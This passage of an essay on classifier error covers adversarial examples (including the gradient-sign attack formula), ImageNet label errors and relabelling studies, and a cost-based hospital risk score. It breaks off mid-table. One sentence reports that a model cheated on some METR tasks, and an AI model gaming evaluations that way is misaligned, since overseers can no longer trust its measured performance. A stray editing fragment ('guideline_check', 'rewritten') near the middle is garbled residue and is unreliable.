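Saying that the classifier answered for the wrong reason could simply be a warning about other pictures. If someone replaced the snow with grass, the output would change even though the animal had not. On that reading, the reason for an answer is wrong if the same rule gives wrong answers for other pictures, and there is no additional kind of error.

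But the classifier may never be used elsewhere. Suppose a camera stands on a mountain path where wolves pass only when there is snow and a sled team's huskies pass only in summer. The snow rule never gives a wrong answer there. Whether snow is a bad reason for the classification then depends on what the user wants. The outputs are good enough for a ranger who wants to count wolves, but they would mislead a biologist who hoped to learn how wolves differ from huskies, because the classifier has not learned any such difference.

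Relying on the background is not always a fault. People recognise objects faster in familiar settings, as Geirhos and colleagues mention, although they cope much better than networks when the setting is missing. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that forcing a medical model to ignore differences between groups may remove a shortcut, but may also remove a legitimate difference in how a disease appears. Telling which has happened requires knowing how the disease works and what doctors want the model to detect.

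Someone who didn't know what the wolf classifier was for could still use LIME to discover that it responds to snow. The students saw this as a reason to distrust the classifier because the experimenters had asked them how it told wolves from huskies. If the experimenters had asked how the ski resort's program finds snow, the same explanations would have been a reason to trust it.

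## The panda labelled a gibbon: adversarial examples

The students needed LIME to discover that the wolf classifier relied on snow, but the snow was visible in the photographs. Other classifiers respond to patterns that people cannot see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a test of GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. The network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. When the researchers added a very faint pattern, it labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

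An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier's output changes in a way people judge wrong. Because this definition relies on human judgement, researchers who want to measure the problem need a test that a computer can apply, and they have not agreed on one.

### How to turn a panda into a gibbon

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues kept the weights the same and adjusted the picture to raise it:

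$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here *x* is the picture as a list of numbers, θ is the weights, *y* is the label and *J* is the loss. The gradient, ∇ₓ*J*, is the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the picture. The sign function reduces each slope to +1 or −1, so every number moves up or down by the same small amount ε. An attacker who doesn't know the right label can use the network's own output as *y*, which pushes the network away from its original answer.

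For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that he altered the finer-grained numbers that the network takes as input, and that the change does not affect the 8-bit version used for publication. The network labelled the pattern alone "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2 per cent confidence, so the pattern is not a faint picture of a gibbon.

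Such a small change to each number can have a large effect because there are so many numbers. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of 100,000 numbers, as the Perceptron did with its inputs, and every coefficient is 0.01 or −0.01. If each number moves by 0.007 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 7. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically move by only about 0.02. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave enough like such sums to be vulnerable in the same way. They also tested a simple classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent when they moved each pixel by a quarter of the range from white to black.

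Networks with different designs and different training data often mislabel the same altered picture. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that even very accurate classifiers do not learn "the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. They compared what the classifiers learn to a Potemkin village, a façade that works on ordinary pictures but fails on unusual ones.

### Three definitions of an adversarial error

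Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers were using three different definitions. Write *h* for the classifier, *c* for the function that gives the right answers, *x* for the original input and *x'* for an altered input within some agreed distance of it. The attack succeeds under each definition if:

- **Prediction change:** *h(x')* ≠ *h(x)*. The output is no longer what it was.
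- **Corrupted instance:** *h(x')* ≠ *c(x)*. The output differs from the right answer for the original input.
- **Error region:** *h(x')* ≠ *c(x')*. The output differs from the right answer for the altered input.

Suppose *x* is a scan of a handwritten 3. The table shows five things that could happen when somebody alters it.

| Altered scan shows | Output before | Output after | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
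|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | No | No | Yes |

The definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original and the alteration leaves the right answer unchanged, as in the top row. Diochnos and colleagues accept that both conditions can hold for pictures that look alike to people, but not that they always hold. In the fourth row, the alteration turns the 3 into a 5 and the classifier correctly answers "5", yet two of the definitions count this as a successful attack.

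A stranger with only the program and a measure of distance could test for a prediction change. Testing for a corrupted instance also requires the original input's label, which the label file may contain. The error-region definition requires the right answer for an altered input that nobody has labelled. Diochnos and colleagues still prefer it, because it is the only one of the three definitions that guarantees the classifier got the altered input wrong.

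Even a perfect classifier has to change its output somewhere, so a changed prediction isn't necessarily an error. Suppose an employer wants to block a message only if it is bulk mail and has an unsubscribe link, and the filter does exactly that. Changing one feature is enough to change the output for three of the four combinations of these features, and changing both changes it for the fourth. An attacker who can alter both features therefore always succeeds under the prediction-change definition, but never succeeds under the error-region definition, because the filter's output is always correct.

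One could turn a photograph of a panda into a photograph of a gibbon through thousands of changes, each too small to see. A classifier that labels both photographs correctly must change its answer at some step, so it will give different labels to two pictures that look the same. GoogLeNet was wrong because it changed its answer while the picture still clearly showed a panda, and one can't describe that error without saying what the picture shows.

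Diochnos and colleagues also proved that some vulnerability follows from having any errors. Suppose the inputs are strings of 10,000 zeros and ones, all equally likely, and a classifier is wrong about 1 per cent of them. For half of all strings, changing about 117 digits or fewer is enough to produce a string that the classifier gets wrong. This holds for every such classifier, whatever the right answers are. The theorem does not cover photographs, which are nothing like random strings, or classifiers with no errors, such as the email filter when judged by the bulk-mail column.

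### A 3 that becomes a 5

Engineers often defend a network by training it to give the same answer for every picture within a set distance of a training example. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that this can cause the opposite mistake. They turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and networks that were too insensitive to change still answered "3". In this case, shown in the last row of the table, the prediction has not changed and still matches the original label, so only the error-region definition counts it as an error.

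The usual measures of distance between pictures don't account for what the pictures show. One common measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. By this measure, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple can be as small a change as adding random speckle that leaves the bird easy to recognise.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the problem on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, their program searched for the most similar example of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it. They showed the results to people and counted an attack as successful if more than 70 per cent agreed on a digit other than the original. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of the range from white to black, the program succeeded with 37 per cent of the digits. Alterations made by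 hand succeeded with 88 per cent.

One of the networks they tested was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label for 87 per cent of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the altered digits, its labels matched people's only 60 per cent of the time when the program had made the alterations and 12 per cent when they were made by hand, which is about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The guarantee still held, because the network kept the original label even when a change turned one digit into another.

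Earlier papers report the same weakness in networks that classify photographs. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) shows a set of visibly different pictures for which an ImageNet network outputs exactly the same 1,000 category probabilities. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that training networks to resist small changes made them more likely to miss changes that mattered.

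An ideal measure of distance would always put two pictures of the same category closer together than two pictures of different categories. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone who had one could classify a new picture by copying the label of the nearest example. So we can't identify all the harmless changes to a picture without already being able to classify pictures perfectly.

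Tramèr and colleagues treat the majority's reading as the right answer. That is reasonable for handwriting, but a post office that wants to know where the sender meant a letter to go could say that a digit the sender wrote as a 3 is still a 3, even if everyone now reads it as a 5.

### Networks that learn from apparently wrong labels

The comparison with a Potemkin village suggests that the panda's faint pattern is meaningless and that a better network would ignore it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such patterns often carry real information about the category. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and a reduced version of ImageNet:

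1. Train a network on the photographs and their usual labels.
2. Pick a new category for each training photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule. For instance, the rule might turn every "dog" into "cat".
3. Alter each photograph slightly so that the network labels it with the new category.
4. Replace the old label with the new one. To a person, the dog still looks like a dog, and the label "cat" looks like a mistake.
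5. Train a second network on these altered photographs and new labels only.
6. Test the second network on ordinary photographs with their usual labels.

| What the tested network learned from | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, usual labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

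The fixed-rule result is the most striking, because everything a person can see in those training photographs is paired with the wrong label. If the second network had learned what dogs look like to us, it would have labelled the dogs in the test "cat". It got 43.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, so it must have learned largely from the tiny alterations. Similar patterns must therefore help to identify animals and objects in ordinary photographs.

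Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that computes a number from a picture. With two categories, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y* · *f(x)* is positive on average. It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change, δ, to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

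Suppose one feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, another is 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, and an attacker can shift either by up to 0.1. For a cat, the attacker can lower the first feature only to 0.9 but can lower the second to −0.05, the value for a dog. Ordinary training uses both features because both help predict the label. Someone has to choose Δ, the set of permitted changes, and this choice determines which features count as robust.

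In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training photographs so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an attack-resistant network still helped predict the label. Networks trained on these photographs in the ordinary way resisted attacks fairly well, so the brittleness depends partly on the data. They call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because networks use whatever predicts the label, and people decide which changes shouldn't matter.

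This weakens the case for calling the network defective. If certain faint patterns are more common in photographs of gibbons, a network that responds to them is doing what its training rewarded, like the skin-cancer network that relied on ink marks. But the label "gibbon" is still false, because the patterns were added to a photograph of a panda. Ilyas and colleagues measured success by the usual labels, so their experiment shows that invisible patterns help to predict categories that people chose, but it doesn't provide another standard by which the panda is a gibbon.

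### Objections to the experiment

The online journal *Distill* published several responses to the experiment, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Gabriel Goh pointed out that when the new labels are random, an alteration may slightly strengthen the visible features of the new category, so the second network could learn a little from those. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but replied that this can't explain the fixed-rule result, where the visible features still indicate the old category.

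Eric Wallace argued that the second network is in effect copying the first, which had learned from correct labels. He showed that a network can learn something useful from another network's mistakes. Suppose a mediocre network labels anything green "frog", including a horse in a field. A new network trained on those labels will learn to associate green with frogs, and will then get many real frogs right. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is what they meant. The second network can have a different design from the first, so it isn't copying the weights. The first network passes on patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs.

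Given Wallace's objection, it would be misleading to say that the second network learned to recognise dogs from wrong labels alone, because the correct labels had shaped every alteration. But the patterns must still be present in ordinary photographs, or the second network could not have used them there.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that didn't fool other networks, and a new network trained on them did not learn to classify well, so some adversarial examples are just bugs. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They claim that fixing such bugs would not remove the examples that rely on useful patterns. The cause of adversarial examples remains in dispute. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has separate units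 for.

### Patterns that the instrument helps to make

The patterns that make a network label a panda a "gibbon" could be artefacts, a third possibility besides meaningless noise and real features of the animals. An artefact is a pattern that comes from the interaction between an instrument and what it measures. The bright rings of lens flare, for example, are not in the landscape, but they aren't random, since they depend on where the sun was. Networks that generate pictures used to leave a faint checkerboard in them, which engineers traced to the way the networks enlarged images. The patterns behind the "gibbon" label could likewise come from the way a network processes photographs, and still help it predict labels.

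An artefact can mislead people who don't know its cause and inform those who do. The horn of an approaching train sounds higher than it would at rest. A listener who has never heard of the Doppler effect may think the horn itself is higher-pitched, but an engineer can use the change in pitch to calculate the train's speed. The same change is a nuisance to a musician trying to write down the horn's true note.

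Researchers can investigate whether a pattern is an artefact without knowing what anyone wants from the classifier, by training networks of different designs on the same photographs and checking whether they all use it. Adversarial examples that fool many networks are some evidence that the pattern belongs to the photographs and not to one network's design, though the networks may simply process images in similar ways. Even if the pattern is an artefact, the train horn example suggests that relying on it is not necessarily a mistake. Using it may help a classifier that only has to sort unaltered photographs but hurt one that has to withstand attackers.

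### The same computation as explanation and attack

Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan, and the applicant asks why. The bank can search for the smallest change to her application that would have changed the answer, and tell her that she would have got the loan if her income had been £2,000 higher. This is called a counterfactual explanation. Now suppose a fraudster runs the same search and enters the higher income on a false application. The mathematics is identical:

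$$\text{minimise } d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') = t,$$

where *d* is the distance between the two inputs and *t* is the output that somebody wants. For the panda, *t* could be "gibbon".

Kieran Browne and Ben Swift ask why people call the result of the same computation an explanation in some cases and an attack in others. They answer that an explanation has to be about things that mean something to people, such as income. A list of 100,000 tiny pixel changes describes just as accurately what would have changed the output, but people learn nothing about pandas from it.

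The loan case suggests another difference. If the applicant really earns £2,000 more, the altered application is true and the new answer may be right. If her income hasn't changed, the program has approved someone it was supposed to refuse. Both applications contain the same numbers, so neither the program nor the search can distinguish them. To judge whether the approval is an error, one has to know what she earns and that the bank wants the program to respond to real incomes.

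### Strange errors

A person might mistake a wolf for a husky, but a change too faint to see wouldn't make anyone mistake a panda for a gibbon. The philosophers Charles Rathkopf and Bert Heinrichs call machine mistakes that make little sense from a human point of view "strange errors". Such errors are a practical problem even when rare, because users can't guess when to expect them. A doctor who knows that a colleague struggles with blurred X-rays can check the blurred ones, but can't tell which X-rays to check when a network fails on ones that look clear.

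Some of these errors are less strange than they seem. The psychologists Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people adversarial images made by several methods and asked which label a computer would choose. People guessed far better than chance. They may have been judging what an image resembled rather than what they believed it showed, as someone can say a coat on a chair looks like a sleeping cat without believing it is one. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) reports that alterations designed to fool several networks at once sometimes look more meaningful to people.

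An error that people share is still an error. If everyone who glanced at the altered photograph also saw a gibbon, it would be an optical illusion, and the animal would still be a panda. We can learn from strange mistakes how the classifier differs from us, which matters for deciding when to rely on it, but their strangeness isn't what makes them mistakes.

### How small a change has to be

Researchers have reduced the problem by including adversarial examples in training. In the experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, this lowered one network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. But attacks were still a problem for much newer models in 2026. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes attacks on models that handle both pictures and text. These attacks changed no pixel value by more than 8/255 of its range.

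These later studies use the word "imperceptible" more carefully. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* makes "no claim of invisibility", because people can see some of its alterations if they look closely. It compares the alterations with everyday changes to a picture using LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to people. The alterations averaged 0.067, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing the picture, and 0.006 for saving it again as a high-quality JPEG.

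text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed 330 participants 50 images each, some unaltered and some with changes of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255, and asked which had been altered. Before they started, the participants saw an image with a change of 8/255, the limit that the other study calls small, as an example of a highly altered picture.

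### Whether "too small to see" is a human standard

When researchers say that people can't see an alteration, they usually mean it as evidence that the right answer has not changed. For the panda, there is better evidence, because the photograph was of a panda and changing the image file afterwards didn't change the animal. Once people have decided that the label names the kind of animal photographed, "gibbon" is wrong whether or not anyone can see the alteration. Human perception matters more with handwritten digits, at least if the right answer is defined as the digit people read. In that case, a change that nobody notices can't alter the right answer.

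Goodfellow and colleagues also give a reason for ignoring small changes that doesn't depend on human eyesight. If a camera can't record differences below a certain size, those differences carry no information about the scene, so a classifier shouldn't respond to them. Anyone could look up the camera's precision without knowing what the classifier is for. But this argument covers only changes too small to record. An ordinary image file can record a change of 8/255, which is eight times its smallest step.

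Goodfellow and colleagues made a larger change when they altered the value of MNIST pixels by 0.25. They argued that this should not matter, because each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the digits. However, a limit that is harmless for one kind of alteration may not be for another. When Tramèr and colleagues allowed changes of 0.3, their program found alterations that changed how people read 21 per cent of the digits.

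A classifier should sometimes detect a change that nobody can see. Suppose a newspaper wants a program that sorts photographs into "as the camera recorded it" and "altered afterwards". Its picture editor submits the original panda photograph and the copy with the faint pattern, stored precisely enough to preserve the difference. Both show a panda, and no reader could tell them apart, but the program is wrong if it gives them the same label.

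## ImageNet: when the answer key is wrong or disputed

The photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "gibbon" clearly showed a panda, but many of ImageNet's own labels are less certain. Researchers have ranked image classifiers for more than a decade by how often they match these labels, and several teams have now rechecked the labels.

### How ImageNet got its labels

As Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) explain in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, ImageNet's creators first took categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. They then entered each category's name into search engines and used that category as the proposed label for the pictures they found. Paid workers on the website Mechanical Turk saw the definition of one category and a grid of pictures, and ticked every picture that contained such an object. The creators kept a picture if a convincing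 majority had ticked it.

The workers were asked about one category at a time and did not know what the others were. Someone asked whether a picture contains a quill may well tick a feather boa, not knowing that "feather boa" is also a category. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found this mistake, and a school bus labelled "passenger car", when they re-examined the labels for *Are we done with ImageNet?* The official description of the dataset, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), reports a check in which 99.7 per cent of labels were correct. Later studies that let people compare categories found far more errors, probably in part because they asked a different question.

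Each picture also has only one label, however many objects it shows. One photograph labelled "monitor" also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mouse and a lamp, which all have their own ImageNet categories. The workers had instructions to ignore other objects, so nobody judged that the monitor was the most important thing in the picture, but a classifier that answers "desk" is still marked wrong. Tsipras and colleagues asked people to name all the objects in 10,000 pictures and found that 2,156 contained objects from several categories. In 650 of those, most people thought the main object was something other than what the label named.

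When a picture shows several objects, a classifier can do better than chance at guessing which one the label names. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a program that recognised every object and picked one at random would match the label on 29.9 per cent of the "desktop computer" pictures. Two of the best classifiers matched it on 71.1 per cent. They had apparently learned how ImageNet's creators collected pictures as well as what the pictures show. That improves a classifier's score but does not help someone who wants to know what is on a desk.

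### What people found when they checked

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 pictures that researchers normally use to test classifiers. They collected suggested labels from six classifiers and kept the original label wherever all six agreed with it. For the other 24,889 pictures, five people judged whether each suggested label applied. Beyer and colleagues then combined these judgments using a statistical method that estimates each person's reliability. The new key has 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures and leaves out the 3,163 pictures that ended up with no label. An output is right if it matches any of a picture's labels.

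By this key, the original labels are right 90.02 per cent of the time, and two classifiers do better. Recent progress also looks smaller. Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the classifiers, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for false labels with a program that flagged 5,440 ImageNet pictures for which a trained network predicted another category with high confidence. Five workers looked at each picture, and the label counted as an error if fewer than three accepted it. They found 2,916 errors, or 5.83 per cent of the test pictures. Experts who took much longer over each picture also found errors in 16 per cent of a sample the program had not flagged, which suggests the true error rate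 is closer to 20 per cent.

Correcting these errors hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 classifiers. But on the mislabelled pictures for which people agreed on a better label, switching to that label nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at reproducing the labellers' habitual mistakes. However, a ResNet-50 had proposed the corrected labels, which may have favoured similar networks.

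*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviews every apparent mistake that a leading classifier made on 20,000 pictures that already had multiple labels. A panel of five reduced the count from 676 to 378. The panel accepted "bagel" for an unbaked bagel that ImageNet labels "dough". It also accepted "taxi" for a yellow car with no obvious sign that it was one, because the panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and found that its taxis were the same model with the same design of number plate. But about 40 per cent of the remaining mistakes were obvious, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for some pieces of dough.

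*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough relabelling so far. Seven trained annotators labelled all 50,000 pictures from scratch. They found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, a third of the pictures needed more than one label, and 3.8 per cent of the pictures showed nothing from any ImageNet category.

| Study | What the labels test | Error rate before | Error rate after |
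|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 17.1% |
| | BiT-L | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| | NoisyStudent-L2 | 11.6% | 9.5% |
| | ImageNet's original labels | 0% | 10.0% |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | ViT-3B | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| Volkov and colleagues | EffNetV2 | 12.9% | 11.8% |
| | SigLIP2-g | 13.3% | 11.0% |
| | EVA-02 | 8.7% | 8.6% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 22.4% |

EffNetV2 scores higher than SigLIP2-g on the old labels but lower on the new ones. Classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels, such as EVA-02, gain least from the new labels. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 gain most, presumably because they never learned ImageNet's labelling conventions. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) similarly argues that classifiers seem to do worse on ImageNetV2, a later collection made in much the same way, partly because more of its pictures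 need several labels.

The new keys do not agree with each other either. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared Beyer's and Volkov's keys and found that they agree on whether the original label is correct for only 86 per cent of pictures. Guo also collected the 1,892 pictures that all of 66 classifiers got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict in the newer key, 61 per cent had a wrong label. Researchers who build a harder test from the items that current classifiers get wrong will therefore include many wrong labels. OpenAI found a similar problem in February 2026 when it audited SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had checks that rejected correct repairs.

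### From 10 per cent to 6 per cent without a changed output

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 pictures, and 100 of its labels differ from the recorded ones. A team then relabels every picture, accepting any object the picture clearly shows.

| | Right by the new labels | Wrong by the new labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right by the old labels | 885 | 15 | 900 |
| Wrong by the old labels | 55 | 45 | 100 |
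| **Total** | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The error rate falls from 10 to 6 per cent. For the 15 pictures in the top row, the old label was false and the classifier had repeated it. Reviewing only a classifier's apparent mistakes, as Vasudevan and colleagues did, can never raise its measured error rate. A team that did so here would have missed these 15 pictures and reported 4.5 per cent.

Vasudevan and colleagues clearly think the classifier was wrong 6 per cent of the time all along, not 10 per cent until the team finished its work, since they say that the old labels underestimated the classifiers. Dennett's coin acceptor is different. Panamanians later wanted it to accept balboas, but nobody would say that the Americans had therefore miscounted its errors.

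I would be too quick to treat all 55 reprieved outputs alike, though, and the example can be split.

 

Suppose the old label was false for 25 of them, and for the other 30 it named one object while the classifier named another. Correcting only the false labels gives 100 − 25 + 15 = 90 errors, or 9 per cent, so the old figure was a mismeasurement. The further fall from 9 to 6 per cent comes from a new rule about what counts as a correct answer. Someone who wanted the classifier to name the labelled object could keep the old rule without getting any fact wrong.

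### Why the label cannot be the final standard

One ImageNet photograph is labeled "Saharan horned viper". Volkov and colleagues used reverse image search to trace the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake is a sidewinder, a different species that looks nearly identical to non-experts. If the recorded label determined the right answer, "Saharan horned viper" would be right by definition, and no label could be false. Calling the label wrong therefore requires a standard other than the label itself.

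The relabellers trust their labels more than the older ones partly because their annotators could compare categories and look up species, which is a reason to think they were more likely to be right about the snake. Someone who treats labels as final could reply that an older label is "wrong" only in the sense that it differs from a newer one. But the newer label differs from the older one just as much, so the difference alone gives no reason to prefer either. Where two new labels conflict, that person also cannot ask which is mistaken.

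Labels can still be final for scoring, like a referee's decision. If the organisers of a contest rank entries by the recorded labels, a program that answers "sidewinder" loses a point. People can accept that score and still say that the label is wrong.

### Intentions, words and snakes

The labellers' intentions do little to settle whether a label is wrong. Whoever ticked the viper picture meant to tick it. They made a mistake only because they also meant to answer truthfully, and whether they did so depends on what "horned viper" means and what kind of snake it was. Their intentions help even less with the picture of the desk, because no labeller had any view about whether "monitor" was a better answer than "desk".

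The meaning of the word is a better candidate for the standard of correctness. ImageNet labels one insect "bee", but the classifier that Vasudevan and colleagues studied classified it as "fly". The insect is a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly. English speakers and zoologists settled what "bee" means without considering image classifiers, so someone who knew nothing about ImageNet's purpose could correct the label with a field guide. Word meanings do depend on people's purposes in a broad sense, since we have a word for taxis because people want rides, but these are not the purposes of the classifier's operators.

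However, a category's name often isn't enough to decide which pictures belong in it. The ordinary meanings of words don't determine when dough becomes a bagel, or whether a toy gun is a gun. ImageNet also has separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and dictionary definitions don't help distinguish their pictures. Vasudevan and colleagues therefore used the pictures already in a category to work out its boundaries, even where these conflicted with the ordinary definition. Volkov and colleagues renamed some categories because the old names did not fit the pictures.

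Renaming a category can greatly change the number of wrong labels. Suppose a category called "horned viper" contains 45 sidewinders and 5 horned vipers. Under that name 45 labels are wrong, but only 5 are wrong if the team renames the category "sidewinder". Renaming doesn't change any snake's species, and the choice of name depends on what people want to use the category for.

A picture contains many facts about objects, and those facts do not determine which of them a classifier should report. The facts themselves seem the least dependent on anyone's task. The snake was a sidewinder before anybody photographed it, and the yellow car was a taxi whether or not the panel could prove it. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object. This produced labels for objects a few dozen pixels across that people could recognise only by zooming in and considering the context,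 so the team changed the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing. One picture labelled "balloon" also contains a minivan, and the only dispute is whether an answer key should include it.

Northcutt's figures roughly show how often each kind of problem arises. Of the 2,916 labels that workers rejected, 1,428, or about half, had a replacement that most workers accepted. These labels look plainly false. For another 597, most workers said that both the old label and the suggested one applied, so whether the old label is an error depends on the rule for pictures with several objects. Workers chose neither label for 293 and reached no majority for 598. Those 598 may include pictures that are hard to label but have a definite answer, as well as pictures whose labels have vague boundaries.

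The middle position, on which people choose the categories and facts settle the rest, needs one amendment to fit these cases. Besides choosing a word for each category, people have to decide how to treat borderline cases and everything else in the picture, and they usually discover that they need to make these decisions only as they go along. Once they have made them, the label on the viper is false whatever the operator would prefer.

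### A network that has memorised a wrong label

Networks can memorise the labels of individual training pictures. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 of the 50,000 test pictures have pixel-for-pixel copies in ImageNet's training set, each with a different label from the test picture. A ResNet-50 trained on the full set matched the test label on only 26.9 per cent of these pictures, while one trained without the duplicates matched 40.2 per cent. The first network had probably memorised some of the training labels and repeated them.

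The researchers could check 331 of the duplicated pictures against multiple labels, and the training label was acceptable for most of them (219). Under the more generous scoring, the network's accuracy on the duplicates rose from 80.1 per cent before the removal to 82.1 per cent after.

For a cleaner case, suppose a training file contains 1,000 photographs of sidewinders, one of which is labelled "horned viper". The network learns to answer "horned viper" for that photograph and "sidewinder" for the other 999. Its training loss is almost zero and it is doing what its training rewarded, so in Turing's terms there is no error of functioning. But its answer for the mislabelled photograph is false, because it has copied the labeller's mistake.

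This is awkward for anyone who thinks that training sets the standard, because a network that answered "sidewinder" for all 1,000 would then be the one in error. They can reply that the standard comes from the overall pattern in the labels, and that a label that breaks the pattern is noise. A stranger could look for such noise without knowing what the labels are for. Beyer and colleagues did something like this. They trained a network on nine tenths of ImageNet's training pictures, used it to predict the labels of the remaining tenth, and repeated this for each tenth. They then discarded every picture whose label did not match the prediction, which left about 90 per cent of the pictures. A ResNet-50 trained for a long time on the full set scored 81.6 per cent by their new answer key, while one trained for equally long on the reduced set scored 83.3 per cent.

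But the reply works only for isolated mistakes. If the labeller had called all 1,000 sidewinders "horned viper", nothing in the file would stand out, and a stranger who looks only for patterns would keep 1,000 false labels. An unusual label can also be correct. If the odd photograph really did show a horned viper, the stranger would discard a true label.

### Errors as failures at a task

According to Campolo, the habit of treating labels as given goes back to Rosenblatt, who wrote that his work on the Perceptron required him to re-examine the concept of error. Unlike an astronomer, who never learns a star's true position, Rosenblatt knew the desired response in advance. The word "desired" came from behaviourist psychology, in which experimenters reward an animal for doing what they want. Campolo argues that the tasks then acquire a social reality, as researchers compete on the same tests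 and take a better score as evidence of a human-like ability. In his view, the scores show as much about which tasks people value as about the machines.

When Beyer and colleagues relabelled ImageNet images, they combined the answers of five fallible people to estimate which labels really applied, much as astronomers combined conflicting sightings of a star. The older notion of error is therefore still used to check the labels that are assumed to be correct under the newer one. It has the same weakness as before, because combining five people's answers removes individual slips but not a mistake they all share.

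Campolo is more persuasive about the choice of task, which relabelling cannot check. Labels can be accurate and still record the wrong thing, as when a hospital wants to know which patients need care but trains a program on what they cost. The scoring of a single test can also depend on what its designers mean to measure. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimates ran from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated.

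## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of need

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and help from a team of nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined one of the most widely used software products of this kind. Its manufacturer had trained it on labels that recorded how much patients' care cost rather than how ill they were.

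### What the score predicted

The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used this prediction to classify patients. It automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

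The main sample, from 2013 to 2015, consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. All had insurance.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
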